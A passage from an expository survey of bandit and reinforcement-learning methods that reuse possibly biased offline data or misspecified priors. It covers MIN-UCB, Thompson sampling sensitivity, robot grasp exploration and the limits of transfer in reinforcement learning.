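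The learner gains from the old data in the accurate world only if V is below 0.001, but in the misleading world V is valid for option 2 only if it is at least 0.003. The old data doesn't show which value of V is right, so the learner needs to know something else about the task.

How much MIN-UCB gains also depends on the direction of the error. For a worse option, let

ω = V + old average − current average

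In the guarantee, each old reward then replaces (1 − ω/gap)² of a new try, or nothing if ω is larger than the gap. With a gap of 0.1 and a V of 0.05:

| Old average for the worse option | ω | Share of a new try that each old reward replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too high | 0.10 | 0% |
| Accurate | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.05 too low | 0 | 100% |

Data that understate a bad option's value are more useful than accurate data because they help the learner reject that option sooner. Cheung and Lyu also prove a lower bound with nearly the same formula, so no other method can save much more with the same V.

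In simulated bandits with four options, averaged over 100 runs, MIN-UCB used the old data well when V was 0.2. When V was 0.6, it performed about as well as UCB, while a version that always used the combined bound did worse. Every V in this comparison was a valid limit, so the results don't show what happens when V is too small.

V is hard to find in practice. Cheung and Lyu point to cross-validation and other statistical methods, but these need information about the current task or about similar changes in the past. Their result also means that no algorithm can reliably beat UCB by learning V from the new rewards. *Warm-Starting Contextual Bandits*, by Zhang and colleagues (2019), proposed an algorithm that tries different mixtures of old and new data and doesn't need V. But for ordinary bandits, its guarantee is no better than that of a simple method that ignores the old data.

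In another line of theory, the learner receives a forecast of every option's loss before each choice, and its regret can be small if the forecasts are accurate. Cheung and Lyu explain why this doesn't help with old data. The forecasts have to predict the random outcome of each choice, but old data can provide at most the averages, and even exact averages leave a large error at every step.

### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

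Thompson sampling is a popular alternative to UCB that can use a prior directly. The learner keeps a probability for each possible world, draws a world at random according to these probabilities, and chooses the best option in that world. After seeing the reward, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied the case of two options and two possible worlds. If the prior gives the true world a small probability p, the worst-case regret is about √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it is about √((1 − p)T). With a million choices and constants left out:

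| Prior probability of the true world | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |

In the example behind the bound for small p, option 1 is the best choice in the true world, and option 2 gives the same reward in both worlds. The learner can therefore find out which world is true only by trying option 1, but with a p of 1% it initially does so about once in a hundred choices. The wrong prior makes the learner slower to collect evidence against that prior, just as the old data did in the misleading world.

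If p is zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it. Liu and Li's formulas also assume the true world is among the candidates. If it isn't, the agent's belief may concentrate on the least wrong one, as it can with a set of wrong advisers.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a more reassuring result for short tasks and small errors. They suppose that nature draws each task from a true prior and the learner uses a different one. Over H choices, the learner's expected loss from using the wrong prior is at most

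2H² × (distance between the priors) × B

Here B is the largest possible difference between two options' average rewards, and the distance between the two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. At each step, the chance that the wrong prior changes the learner's choice is at most twice this distance. The proof adds up these chances over the H steps of the task, which gives at most 2H times the distance. If any choice changes, the learner can lose at most H × B in total.

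With ten choices, a distance of 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 choices, the bound is 200, which is more than the 100 the learner could lose. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the growth with H² is unavoidable in the worst case, so even a slightly wrong prior can matter in a long task.

Li, Danielczuk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Grasp Exploration by Leveraging Learned Priors*, tested Thompson sampling on a practical problem. A simulated robot chose among 100 ways to grasp an unfamiliar object, starting from a neural network's estimates of how likely each grasp was to succeed. They varied the strength of this prior by counting it as between 5 and 100 imaginary attempts per grasp. The scores, out of 100, are averages over 3,000 object positions:

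| How the robot chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Always the network's favourite grasp | 54.3 |
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior | 72.1 |
| Thompson sampling, prior worth 5 attempts | 89.4 |
| Thompson sampling, prior worth 50 attempts | 82.6 |
| Thompson sampling, prior worth 100 attempts | 78.9 |
| Always the grasp that was truly best | 94.5 |

All the versions with the network's prior beat the uniform one on average, but a weak prior was best. If the network gives a good grasp only a 10% chance of success and the robot then succeeds with it 20 times in a row, the estimate rises to 82% with a prior worth 5 attempts, but only to 25% with one worth 100. On one object where the network's estimates were too low, the robot found the best grasps with a weak prior but not with a strong one. The network's estimates were usually informative, so the averages don't show that a weak prior is safe when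 the guidance is thoroughly wrong.

### Other problems with the same limit

Regret counts the reward lost during learning, but sometimes only the final choice matters. In *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025) found a similar trade-off for learners that must find the best option in as few tries as possible, with a small, fixed chance of error. Ignoring constants, if accurate data cut the number of tries to a tenth of what a learner without old data needs, some misleading data raise it to about ten times what that learner needs. This holds as the allowed chance of error approaches zero.

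The LUCB-H method also needs a value for V. It calculates upper and lower bounds for each option, with and without the old data, and keeps the smaller upper bound and the larger lower bound. It stops when the leading option's lower bound reaches the highest upper bound among the others.

The limit also applies to a seller who sets prices using biased sales data. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) proves that without knowledge of the bias, no pricing policy can guarantee regret below the order of √T, which a seller without old data can already achieve.

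In full reinforcement learning, actions also determine which states come next. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent with data from an environment where actions have slightly different effects. They proved that if the agent has no information about the difference, this data cannot reduce the number of samples it needs in the worst case by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the transition probabilities may differ by only 0.24 percentage points, when episodes last 20 steps and the policy must come within 0.02 of the best return.

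Qu and colleagues show that an agent can do better if it knows that any change in an action's effects is at least a certain size. It can then detect the changes with a limited number of tries and reuse the old data for actions whose effects haven't changed. The number of samples their algorithm, HySRL, needs grows no faster than for the best methods without old data, and it often needs fewer.

Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, extended the idea behind MIN-UCB to tasks whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions. Their agent estimates the weights once from new data alone and once from old and new data together, then uses whichever estimate is more reliable. Its regret is never of a higher order than that of the same method without old data, but it needs a known limit on how much the environment has changed.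 The gain also depends on how well the old data cover the task. When coverage is poor, the amount of change the agent can tolerate grows in proportion to coverage.

### What carries over from bandits

A bandit is a special case of reinforcement learning, so no reinforcement learning algorithm can avoid the trade-off on every task. RPI counts the learner among its advisers, and APC keeps one actor free of any prior. These designs can limit the damage from bad guidance, but no amount of tuning lets them guarantee a large gain from good guidance without risk.

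But the theorem compares learners with UCB, which explores a bandit about as efficiently as possible. Standard agents that learn from scratch often explore much less efficiently, particularly when rewards are sparse. An agent with wrong guidance can therefore do better than they do without contradicting the theorem, as happened in APC's first maze test.

Falling back on learning from scratch is also much easier in a bandit, where UCB can try all K options in K choices. When rewards are sparse, an agent learning from scratch may never succeed, so relying on uncertain guidance can be worth the risk.

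An agent still discovers some errors more easily than others. If guidance overrates an action, the agent tries it and sees the disappointing result. If guidance underrates the right action, the agent may never try it and so never get the evidence that would correct the error. IBRL could get stuck this way when its critic underrated the learner's own action.
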